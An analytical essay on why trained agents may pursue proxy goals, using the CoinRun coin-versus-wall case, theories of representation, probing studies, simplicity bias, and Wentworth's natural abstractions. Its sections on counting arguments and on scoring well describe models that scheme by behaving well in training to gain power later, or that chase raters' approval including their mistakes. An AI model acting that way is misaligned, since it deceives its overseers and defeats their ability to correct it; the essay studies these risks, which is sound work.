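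In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that, by pure chance, particles come together to form an exact physical replica of him, Swampman. Swampman would talk as Davidson talked, and Davidson's friends wouldn't notice the difference. But no selection or learning has shaped him, so on a history-based theory, his thoughts aren't about anything. Many people find this hard to believe. A similar accident could fill a computer's memory with random numbers that happen to be the weights of a perfect coin-seeker. (An ordinary copy of a trained network isn't like this, since it has its weights because of the original's training.)

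Butlin accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. Millikan and Neander also hold that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken, much as someone in 1700 might have wrongly thought there could be water without H₂O. Papineau instead defends the theory as a description of what representation is in the actual world, where no Swampman exists, and concedes that it would be false if one did. He compares representations to watches. One could define a watch as anything portable that keeps time, whether or not someone designed it to, but he sees no point in doing so because people designed every actual watch.

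Nicholas Shea's theory depends less on a system's history. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content when he first appears, but as Landau and Keren explain, those states could acquire it as he interacts with the world, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. Shea looks for outcomes that a system produces from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that have persisted because of learning, natural selection or their contribution to survival. He also requires internal components that carry information about the relevant parts of the world or mirror their structure. The CoinRun agent reached the coin in many different levels, and this success persisted because it was rewarded, so the agent probably meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on its internal components.

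Shea's theory also leaves it unclear whether the coin or the wall mattered when the two always coincide in training. Developers can resolve this by changing the levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere in the level. Success no longer always coincided with reaching the wall, which leaves less room for the theories to give different answers about the agent's goal.

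### Prediction and natural properties

Daniel Dennett's approach doesn't depend on a system's history, so it can apply to Swampman. On his view, a system has a goal if we can usefully predict what it does by assuming that it pursues that goal sensibly. MacDermott and colleagues have turned this into a measure, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses using the example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse is directed at the cheese to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese. A mouse that wanders at random scores low.

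Once the coin is in the middle of the level, "it wants the wall" predicts the CoinRun agent's behavior better than "it wants the coin". But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. So on Dennett's approach, its goal was to move right, not to reach the coin or the wall.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such tests can never identify a single goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or a full stomach. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for reaching it, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result shows only how well a particular model fits the system. That conclusion seems too strong. There may be no fact about whether the mouse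 would count cream cheese as cheese, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether the CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin. Dennett himself regards some indeterminacy as harmless.

David Lewis answered Kripke's sceptic by arguing that some things really are more alike than others, and his answer applies to goals too. "Coin" is a more *natural* description than "coin until the millionth level and wall after that", so if an agent simply heads for coins, we should interpret it as wanting coins. But "coin" and "wall" seem about equally natural, so naturalness rules out contrived alternatives much better than ordinary ones. And if the agent contains a counter that changes its target at the millionth level, the less natural description is the accurate one.

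| Basis for the agent's target | Coin-seeker | Wall-seeker | Millionth-level agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made its past behaviour succeed (Millikan, Papineau) | coin | coin, which it wrongly locates | coin, with a fault that appears later |
| What training selected it for responding to (Neander, extended) | look of the coin | look of the wall | look of the coin |
| What best predicts or fits its behaviour (Dennett, Lewis) | coin | wall | coin, then wall |

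The first row helps us decide whether an agent has gone wrong. The last row matters more for deciding whether to trust the agent, but nobody can fill it in from the training levels alone.

### Evidence from inside the network

An agent that runs past a coin might not have detected it, or might have detected it but had no goal of collecting it. These failures look the same from outside. A designer would want to fix the agent's perception in the first case and its goal in the second, so it would help to examine the agent's internals to tell which failure occurred.

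Langosco and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent with an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was coming and was used only to train the actor. They gave the critic images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the wall at the end was made permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, although the actor then ran straight through. So the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Looking for a single goal in such an agent may be a mistake.

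Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from a network's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. Their probes recovered a rough map, including the positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map and these plans. But its goal came from the prompt, so the study doesn't show that probes can find a goal learned in training. The stated goal also didn't explain everything the model did. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

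A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether the network uses it, researchers can change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such experiments on agents trained to push boxes around a grid. The researchers used probes to read an agent's plans for particular squares, then tried to steer the agent by altering its internal activity along the directions the probes had found. How well this worked depended on which layer they altered. The results fit the hypothesis that the agent uses these internal states to plan.

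In the same experiment on a CoinRun agent, an engineer would find a state that seems to record the coin's position and change it to a false position without changing the screen. If the agent heads for the false position, the record guides its movements. If it keeps running right, it has a record of the coin but doesn't act on it, at least in that level. This test is more informative than watching the agent play another level because it identifies what the agent's behaviour depends on. The result should hold in any other level where the same mechanism operates.

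A sceptic can answer that internal evidence also fits many interpretations. In the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, a single part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states even under causal tests. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single correct account of how a network works. It matters less for goals, because two accounts can differ on how an agent finds the coin even if both say that the coin is its goal. If they differ on the goal, they will usually predict different behaviour in some level, and an engineer can test the agent there.

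Xu and Rivera tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether training had made it goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard report that Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish models that had learned from sparse feedback from models that had learned from dense feedback, assuming that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness. At best, such a classifier shows that a model has some goal, not which one. Rajcic and Søgaard add that probes, like behavioural tests, have trouble distinguishing a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

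A bigger worry is that analyses of a network's internals are often incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers may find one mechanism that contributes to a behaviour and miss others, and that even a mechanism they have confirmed by experiment may not let them control the behaviour reliably. The review describes these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. For now, though, an engineer who has found the part of a network that steers it towards the coin may still have missed another part that counts levels and will send it to the wall in the millionth.

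## Why training favours some goals over others that fit equally well

An engineer who can't examine every part of a network would still want to know how likely it is to contain a part that counts levels. According to the proxy argument, a network would lack such parts only by luck.

But this follows only if training is about as likely to produce any one of the goals that fit the examples as any other. In fact, learning methods have strong inductive biases, which lead them to favour some rules over others that fit equally well. These biases seem to make the level counter very unlikely. They do less to prevent the wall-seeker, and sometimes they favour it.

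### No free lunch

Any learner that does well on new cases needs an inductive bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show why with a small example. A learner has to work out an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict the output for 0.

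Most people would guess 0. But 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. A learner that treats all functions alike therefore learns nothing about 0 from what it has seen. Insisting on a neat formula doesn't help much either, because this one also fits:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), counting modulo 19

(Counting modulo 19 means starting again from 0 after 18.) The added part is zero at 4, 8 and 11. At 0 it is −352, which equals 9 modulo 19, so this function's value at 0 is 9.

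The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that, averaged over all possible functions, every learner does only as well as guessing on inputs it hasn't seen. A learner that expects simple functions does better when the function is simple, but loses just as much in total across the rest.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model of evolution to argue that experience alone cannot teach a learner which functions to expect. Each creature in a huge population computes one fixed function, and it survives the day only if it gives the right answer for that day's number. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the creatures left after three days are right about those numbers. But if every function was equally common at the start, the survivors will do no better than chance on the fourth day. Selection can produce creatures that generalize only if the original population already contained more of them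 than chance would suggest. In real evolution, the original population probably did, because simple molecular machinery can compute simple functions.

The theorem gives sceptics some support, since it means that training examples never justify what a system does beyond them. In the same sense, past sunrises don't justify the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. But the theorem also counts against the idea that trained networks get new cases right by luck. They do so thousands of times, which a learner without a bias would almost never manage, so they must have a bias that suits the problems people give them.

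### Weighing rules by their length

One such bias favours rules with short descriptions. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. In the simplest version, a rule that takes n bits to describe has weight 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose that "seek the coin" and "seek the wall" each take 20 bits. The millionth-level agent's goal has to include both, plus the level at which the agent switches. Picking out one level from the first 2^20, or about a million, takes another 20 bits, for a total of 60. The coin-seeker's goal then outweighs this one by a factor of 2^40, or about 10^12.

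Goals with a switch are much more numerous, because the switch could come at any level. Even so, their combined weight is small:

| Goal | Bits | Weight of each | How many | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the coin | 20 | 2^−20 | 1 | 2^−20 |
| Seek the wall | 20 | 2^−20 | 1 | 2^−20 |
| Seek the coin up to some level, then the wall | 60 | 2^−60 | about a million (2^20) | 2^−40 |

All the goals with a switch together have about a millionth of the weight of "seek the coin".

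This works only if there are few enough rival goals and the bias is strong enough. If a trillion different 60-bit goals fitted the examples instead of a million, their total weight would equal that of the coin-seeker's goal. In general, rivals that take k more bits than the intended goal carry little weight together as long as there are far fewer than 2^k of them. If the bias were weaker, so that it took two extra bits to halve the weight, the coin-seeker's goal would have weight 2^−10 and each goal with a switch would have 2^−30. A million goals with a switch would then together weigh as much as the coin-seeker's goal.

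The wall-seeker's goal has the same weight as the coin-seeker's whichever way we calculate it. If "wall" took only 15 bits, the wall-seeker's goal would have 32 times the weight. A preference for short descriptions therefore protects well against deviant rivals, but whether it protects against an ordinary rival depends on which goal happens to have the shorter description.

How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, as Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" showed. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has *some* simplicity bias. The claim that neural networks favour simple functions is therefore empty unless we choose a measure of simplicity without looking at which functions networks favour.

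### Networks with a weakened bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied ten-layer networks that read seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers treated a function as simple if its list compressed well, using a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the kind of method that shrinks computer files.

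The researchers first drew random weights 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function each network computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers. Picking one of those at random gave results no better than a coin toss on the other 64, but the trained networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple.

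To test whether something else about neural networks was responsible for this, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions. Each unit in a network has an *activation function*, which determines how strongly it responds to its input. With one common activation function, the bias becomes weaker if the random starting weights are more spread out. Networks with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes on simple functions, although they had the same layers and reached the same perfect score in training.

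Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. That wasn't enough to make simple functions dominate, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the ordinary networks, the probability of each function fell at about the same rate, so the two effects cancelled and no level of complexity dominated. In the weakened networks, the probability fell more slowly, so complex functions dominated because there were so many more of them. The same thing happened in the coin example, where a million rivals caught up once the bias was half as strong.

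Both sorts of network did badly when the target function was very complex. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier study from the same line of research, explains that a bias towards simplicity helps only when the data come from functions that are simple in a similar sense, and will probably hurt when they are close to random. The 2025 experiments with pictures of digits and everyday objects showed a similar pattern to those with yes-or-no inputs.

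More recent work makes the bias easier to inspect. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied small two-layer networks that each correspond to a logical formula such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". They could trace how features formed during training and led to correct answers on new cases. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation and optimisation in neural networks*, reports that such networks are exponentially more likely to compute functions with short formulas. It also shows that *weight decay*, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, strengthens this preference. Designers therefore have some control over the bias, at least in networks this small.

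Researchers also dispute where the bias comes from. Gradient descent might tend to find weights that generalise well, or most of the weight settings that fit the examples might generalise well anyway. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with choosing weights at random until the network fits. Random choice would take far too long, so they estimated its result with a method from statistical physics. Their networks, whose weights were all either +1 or −1, learned to recognise images from 30, 300 or 600 examples. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the number of examples grew.

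Training ends with a setting of the weights, and many settings can produce the same behaviour, so one should count settings rather than goals. A million deviant goals might together correspond to fewer settings than one simple goal does. The proxy argument tends to rely on counting goals, which would then give the wrong idea of which ones to expect.

These networks are all very different from large language models, and most of them were learning to label inputs, not to pursue goals. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training algorithm introduces. Still, the experiments show that a network can reliably learn a rule that works on new cases, even when the rules that fit its training examples far outnumber the examples.

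### The dispute over counting arguments

Arguments from the number of possible goals are common in discussions of AI risk. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether models might scheme, meaning behave well in training in order to get power later. A very wide variety of goals would give a model a reason to scheme, since power is useful for most purposes. A model that scores well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. According to this argument, if we don't know what else training favours, we should think it quite likely that a capable model with high scores is a schemer.

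Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new cases, but one that has only memorized its examples can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore vastly more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce memorizers, which it doesn't. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat possibilities as equally likely just because we know of no reason to prefer one, and that without this assumption there is very little reason to worry about schemers.

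Carlsmith replies that it wasn't unreasonable to expect memorization before anyone had seen how networks behave. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant seems a sensible guess. Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but we still know nothing about his taste in food.

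If networks generalize because training favours some property, Carlsmith wants to know what that property is and whether schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but a schemer's goal could be very simple. Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in the argument that simplicity therefore favours schemers, partly because scheming takes extra reasoning, which might outweigh the advantage of a simple goal. He also complains that people who argue from simplicity often don't make clear what they mean by it.

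Belrose and Pope seem right about deviant rivals. Counting functions would lead one to expect agents that follow the intended rule in training and do something arbitrary afterwards, but experiments don't usually find them. Their parallel gives little reason to rule out ordinary rivals, however. The wall-seeker has not memorized anything, and it would do as well as the coin-seeker on a thousand new levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The success of networks on new cases like those in training is therefore no evidence that training avoids wall-seekers, or schemers that expect to benefit from behaving well.

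### When the simpler goal is the wrong one

The bias that makes networks generalize can also lead them to a proxy. In the experiments with yes-or-no inputs, the function that ordinary networks learned most often was typically simpler than the one the researchers wanted.

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal. It may depend on features that are simpler, or that the network's biases favour for some other reason. It may also be *denser*, meaning the agent succeeds at it more often and so has more to learn from. Their example is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. People can find food several times a day, but it takes decades to see how many descendants they leave. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience often did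 better at the true goal when they trained on a proxy for it.

It isn't always obvious in advance which features are easier for a network to learn. In one experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. It was then tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the diagonal line" are equally short in English, and either goal would have earned full reward in training. Excluding cases where the red line was in the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

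A proxy learned early may also be hard to replace. Networks often learn simple solutions before more complex ones, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers a theory of why this happens in several common designs. An agent that already gets every reward by running to the right may never learn a more complicated goal, because doing so wouldn't improve its score.

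Researchers call an easy feature that gives the right answer in training but not elsewhere a *shortcut*. In a well-known example, a network has to say whether a photograph shows a water bird or a land bird. Most water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the network can do well by looking at the background. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for when a network will do this. They treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels:

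total length = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of bits per example wasted because the rule predicts imperfectly.

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 per photograph, while a rule about the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. With 1,000 photographs, the background rule totals 400 bits and the shape rule 1,100. The totals are equal at 4,500 photographs, and beyond that the shape rule is better. To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether handwritten digits were above or below 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour was also correlated with it. As the training data grew, the networks switched the features they relied on in the order the theory predicted.

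In CoinRun, the coin and the wall predict the reward equally well in the training levels, so D in the formula is the same for both. A million more levels of the same kind would not offset any difference in L, so the designers would have to vary the levels.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion from a different mathematical theory. A learner with few training examples may favour a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one, even if the simple one scores slightly worse in training. They see this as a particular danger when the intended goal is a system of human values, because human values are complicated. But most of the theory concerns an idealized learner, and it is uncertain how closely gradient descent behaves like one.

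The bias may be stronger in the kind of network that most language models use. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared these networks, called *transformers*, with an older, simpler design. The networks read a string of bits and had to determine whether the number of 1s in a hidden half of the positions was odd or even, which is much harder for longer strings. The transformers were less easily misled by wrong training labels, but they struggled to learn the longer patterns even from large amounts of data, while the older design improved steadily with more data. The comparison is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings. If the result holds more widely, transformers may be better at ignoring raters' mistakes but worse at replacing a simple proxy with a more complex goal.

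Designers can change this bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, searched automatically for new activation functions that make a network favour more complex solutions. These did better than the standard one on several kinds of task, including some with shortcuts. But a designer has to know that a shortcut is the problem before making this change, and a weaker preference for simplicity gave worse results in Mingard and colleagues' experiments.

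### Scoring well as a goal

The wall-seeker fits the training scores as well as a coin-seeker does, but a system that aims at the score itself can fit them better. If raters sometimes reward a wrong answer because they share a false belief, a model that pursues their approval will give that answer and score higher on those questions than a model that pursues the designers' goal.

Marty and colleagues' formula suggests how this advantage would grow. Suppose the raters get 1% of their verdicts wrong in a predictable way, and describing the raters, including their mistakes, takes 1,000 more bits than describing the intended goal. A rule that follows the intended goal and allows for a 1% chance of a wrong verdict uses about 0.08 extra bits per verdict. After about 12,400 verdicts, this adds up to more than 1,000 bits, and "whatever the raters will approve of" becomes the shorter description.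 If the mistakes were random, no rule could predict them, and aiming at approval would have no advantage.

The digit experiment included a similar feature, a small watermark on each image that gave a clue to the image's source and so to how its colour related to the answer. A learner that could read the watermarks would predict the training labels better than one that used only shape, but it might fail on images from a new source. There were many watermarks to memorize, so the theory predicts that a learner will ignore them until it has a great deal of data. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a middle range of data in which the learner uses the feature it should. With less data it takes the shortcut, and with more it learns something too specific to the situations it trained in.

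If goals work in the same way, which nobody has established, more feedback would at first help remove crude proxies but might later favour the pursuit of approval. Collecting more verdicts from the same raters would not help with this later problem, but correcting the raters' predictable mistakes would, because a model would then gain nothing by learning those mistakes.

Carlsmith's report distinguishes models that seek reward from schemers and from "training saints", which pursue the goal that the training specifies. A schemer wants a high score because it expects this to lead to power later, whereas a reward-seeker wants the score for its own sake and so doesn't need a long-term plan.

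Training is more likely to produce such a model if the model can easily represent the score. The CoinRun agent had seen only the screen of a video game, so a goal about scoring code would have been very hard for it to learn. A language model has read about exams, graders and AI training. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that simplicity should be relative to the information the learner already has. Writing out the text of *Hamlet* takes a lot of bits, but the title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. Similarly, a model that already has an accurate idea of what raters like needs very little extra information to make that its goal. But the same is true of honesty, or of what the designers want, if the model has already learned those concepts and its versions match ours.

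## Natural abstractions and when two learners must share a concept

A model's idea of honesty is more likely to match ours if the structure of the world leads different learners to form the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks this happens with many everyday concepts and calls the idea the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. If he is right, designers don't have to rule out every other concept that fits their examples, because no ordinary learner would form most of them.

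### Small summaries of large systems

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but an engineer who wants to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do needs to know only the gear's angle. The jiggling of each atom affects the rest of the machine too, but noise soon swamps these tiny effects. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, generalizes from such cases and divides his hypothesis into three claims:

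- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that is relevant far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) explain in *Natural Abstractions* why learners with different aims might learn the same concepts. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to track each of the cat's hairs, because the individual hairs have no effect on the mouse that it could predict. The same would be true for a creature that wanted to feed the cat.

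Wentworth tested the abstractability claim on a simulated network of randomly connected variables. According to a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, distant regions of 110 variables shared only about three to ten dimensions of information, depending on how one counts. This supports the claim for one simple kind of system. The simulation couldn't test human-compatibility, because nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

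Wentworth's favourite evidence for shared concepts, which he gives in AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, is that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A screen of a thousand black-or-white pixels can show 2^1000 pictures, so there are 2^(2^1000) ways to sort those pictures into apples and everything else. A baby who considered all of these equally likely would have to see nearly every possible picture to learn the word, so babies must start with a much shorter list of things a word could mean.

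This is good evidence that people share a short list, but only weak evidence that a neural network would have the same list, because babies and the adults who teach them all have human brains.

### How shared concepts would answer the proxy argument

According to the third step of the proxy argument, whatever distinguishes the intended goal from its rivals exists only in the designers' minds. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, much of that difference exists in the world. A learner that has to predict what happens in CoinRun will find it useful to track the coin, but will have no similar use for the concept "the coin until the millionth level and the wall after that".

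The designers would then only have to point to a concept the learner already has. A reviewer of Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) compares this to someone who doesn't speak your language pointing to one power outlet and then another. You would assume they meant power outlets rather than places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, although both outlets fit that description too.

Pointing to a natural concept with examples works only if such concepts aren't too close together. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine learners that track some weighted sum of a gear's speed and its temperature. If every choice of weights gave an equally natural concept, the concepts would form a continuous range, and no finite number of examples would pick out one. Wentworth claims that natural concepts are roughly discrete. People who have never seen snow may lack the concept, and skiers may divide snow into several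 kinds, but he doesn't expect two people's intuitive notions of snow to differ by an arbitrarily small amount. If a learner had 1,000 separate candidates and each example ruled out half of those left, ten examples would be enough to pick out one.

But "wall" is also on the list. When the coin is always next to the wall, every training level fits both concepts, however short the list is. The hypothesis therefore gives designers much the same protection as a bias towards simple rules. It makes deviant rivals very unlikely but doesn't rule out ordinary ones such as "wall".

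It is also unclear how much of this protection comes from the world and how much from the learner. The same reviewer thinks the patterns a learner finds depend on both. People and image-recognition networks tend to be biased toward patterns that recur, occupy one region of space and time, and consist of smaller patterns close together. So both form the concept of a tree, and neither seems to form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part" unprompted. People can form that concept if asked, which suggests that naturalness comes in degrees.

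### When one concept determines another

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when two learners must share a concept. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and the models assign the same probability to every combination of observations. Each model also contains a *latent variable*, which its owner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain the observations. Alice's latent variable may be nothing like Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers.

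The answer involves two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if, once you know Λ, learning X₁ gives you no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies *redundancy* if either observable is enough to work it out, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* if it satisfies both conditions. Their main example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in two chunks of the gas, some distance apart. An accurate thermometer would give the same reading in either chunk, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk tell you nothing about the details of the other, so temperature also mediates. (Both conditions hold only approximately in a real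 gas.)

The theorem is that any latent variable that mediates must determine any latent variable that is redundant. Let M be the mediator and R the redundant variable. For two observables, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Fix M at some value. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. f₁(X₁) depends only on X₁ and f₂(X₂) only on X₂, so these two quantities are independent as well.
3. By redundancy, both quantities equal R, so they always agree.
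4. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. So R has just one possible value once M is fixed.

To see why the last step holds, suppose Bob's mediator did not determine whether the gas was hot or cold, and each was equally likely. Given the mediator, the two chunks are independent, so half the time one would be hot and the other cold. But chunks of a settled gas always have the same temperature, so the mediator must determine whether the gas is hot or cold.

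Alice therefore knows that if Bob's latent variable mediates, his model contains the information about temperature, however strange that variable is. If Bob's variable is also natural, his variable and Alice's determine each other, so they carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latent variables have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁, observing it again can't tell him anything new about X₂. He can also use X₂. Alice can therefore be sure of recovering her latent variable, whichever variable Bob uses, only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

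### Two thousand coin flips

In practice the conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fail, in bits. The result of tossing a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a result you already know has none. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, then

uncertainty about R once you know M ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red

They work through an example in which Carol has a coin whose probability of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

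Here X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, and the coin's bias is the mediator. Flips of a coin with a known bias are independent, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is zero. The redundant variable is the majority result of the first batch, which Carol can nearly always work out from the second batch alone. If the second batch had 800 heads, most flips in the first were almost certainly heads too, though she can only guess if the second had 500.

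Averaged over the possible second batches, her uncertainty about the majority is 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. A thousand flips determine the coin's bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. The probability of that is 0.06, and the majority then has nearly one bit of uncertainty.

The theorem then gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Before Carol knows anything, the majority result has one bit of uncertainty, so learning the coin's bias must remove at least 88% of it. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation puts the true uncertainty at about 0.04 bits. Carol can read the first batch's majority off that batch exactly, so redundancy fails for only one batch, and a more careful version of the proof lowers the bound to 0.058.

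The example illustrates the theorem, but neither of its variables is quite natural. The majority result doesn't mediate, because "heads won" could mean 510 heads or 990, and the exact count would help Carol predict the next batch. The exact bias does mediate, but 1,000 flips aren't enough to determine it to many decimal places. If Carol rounded the bias, she could recover it more easily from one batch, but it would explain less of the relation between the batches, and two sensible learners might round it differently.

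### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how likely every observation is, which is the assumption that matters most for an agent in new situations. Suppose that two learners see only the original CoinRun training levels, and that one keeps track of the coin and the other of the wall. In these levels you can work out either position from the other, so the two variables carry the same information and the learners share a concept by the theorem's standard. Once someone moves the coin, the old probabilities no longer apply, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the learners share a concept.

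A defender of the proxy argument could fairly say that this repeats the fifth step, since agreement is assured only in situations both learners have observed. But the range of situations can be much wider here, because the theorem concerns everything the learners observe, not just the cases that designers score. A language model is trained on passages about coins in pockets, fountains and museums, hardly any of which its designers score, and it has to distinguish coins from walls to predict the text. It may then have much less to learn from the scored examples. Another reviewer of *Alignment By Default* restates Wentworth's idea this way, in terms of learning theory.

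Approximation errors also matter more when conditions change. An error measured in bits is an average over the shared range of situations, so a small error can hide complete disagreement in rare cases. If two yes-or-no concepts differ in one random situation in 10,000, knowing one leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the other. If those rare situations later make up half of what the system meets, the concepts will disagree half the time.

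Some observables have no natural latent variable for two learners to share. Suppose two weather stations each report rain or no rain, and they agree on three days out of four. All four combinations of reports occur, so the only quantity you could always work out from either report alone is a constant, which can't explain why the stations tend to agree. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent variable exists only when the observables become independent once you know some quantity that each of them determines. Temperature nearly meets this standard, but nobody has shown that helpfulness does. If it doesn't, the theorem doesn't help designers even within the training distribution.

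The theorem also concerns what information a learner has, not how the learner stores it. Bob's latent variable could be a list of every molecule in one chunk of gas. The temperature follows from the list, but Bob may never have calculated it. Wentworth notes in *Alignment By Default* that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about its trees, yet no part of it is the concept of a tree. He expects real learners to form the concept because passing so much detail around would take more resources than they have. That seems plausible, but it is a further claim about learners with limited resources. In the AXRP interview he grants that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out.

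Finally, the proof does not address goals. Alice and Bob may both have the concept of a coin while only Alice wants coins. An agent in training can also have a concept without pursuing it, but its behavior may not show this. If the coin is always at the wall during training, an agent that knows exactly where the coin is but wants to reach the wall will behave perfectly until the coin is placed somewhere else.

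### Natural or merely convergent

Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because both have to move quickly through water. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that learners similarly come to share concepts because they face similar data and similar pressures, such as the need to compress what they learn. They may stop sharing those concepts when either the data or the pressures change.

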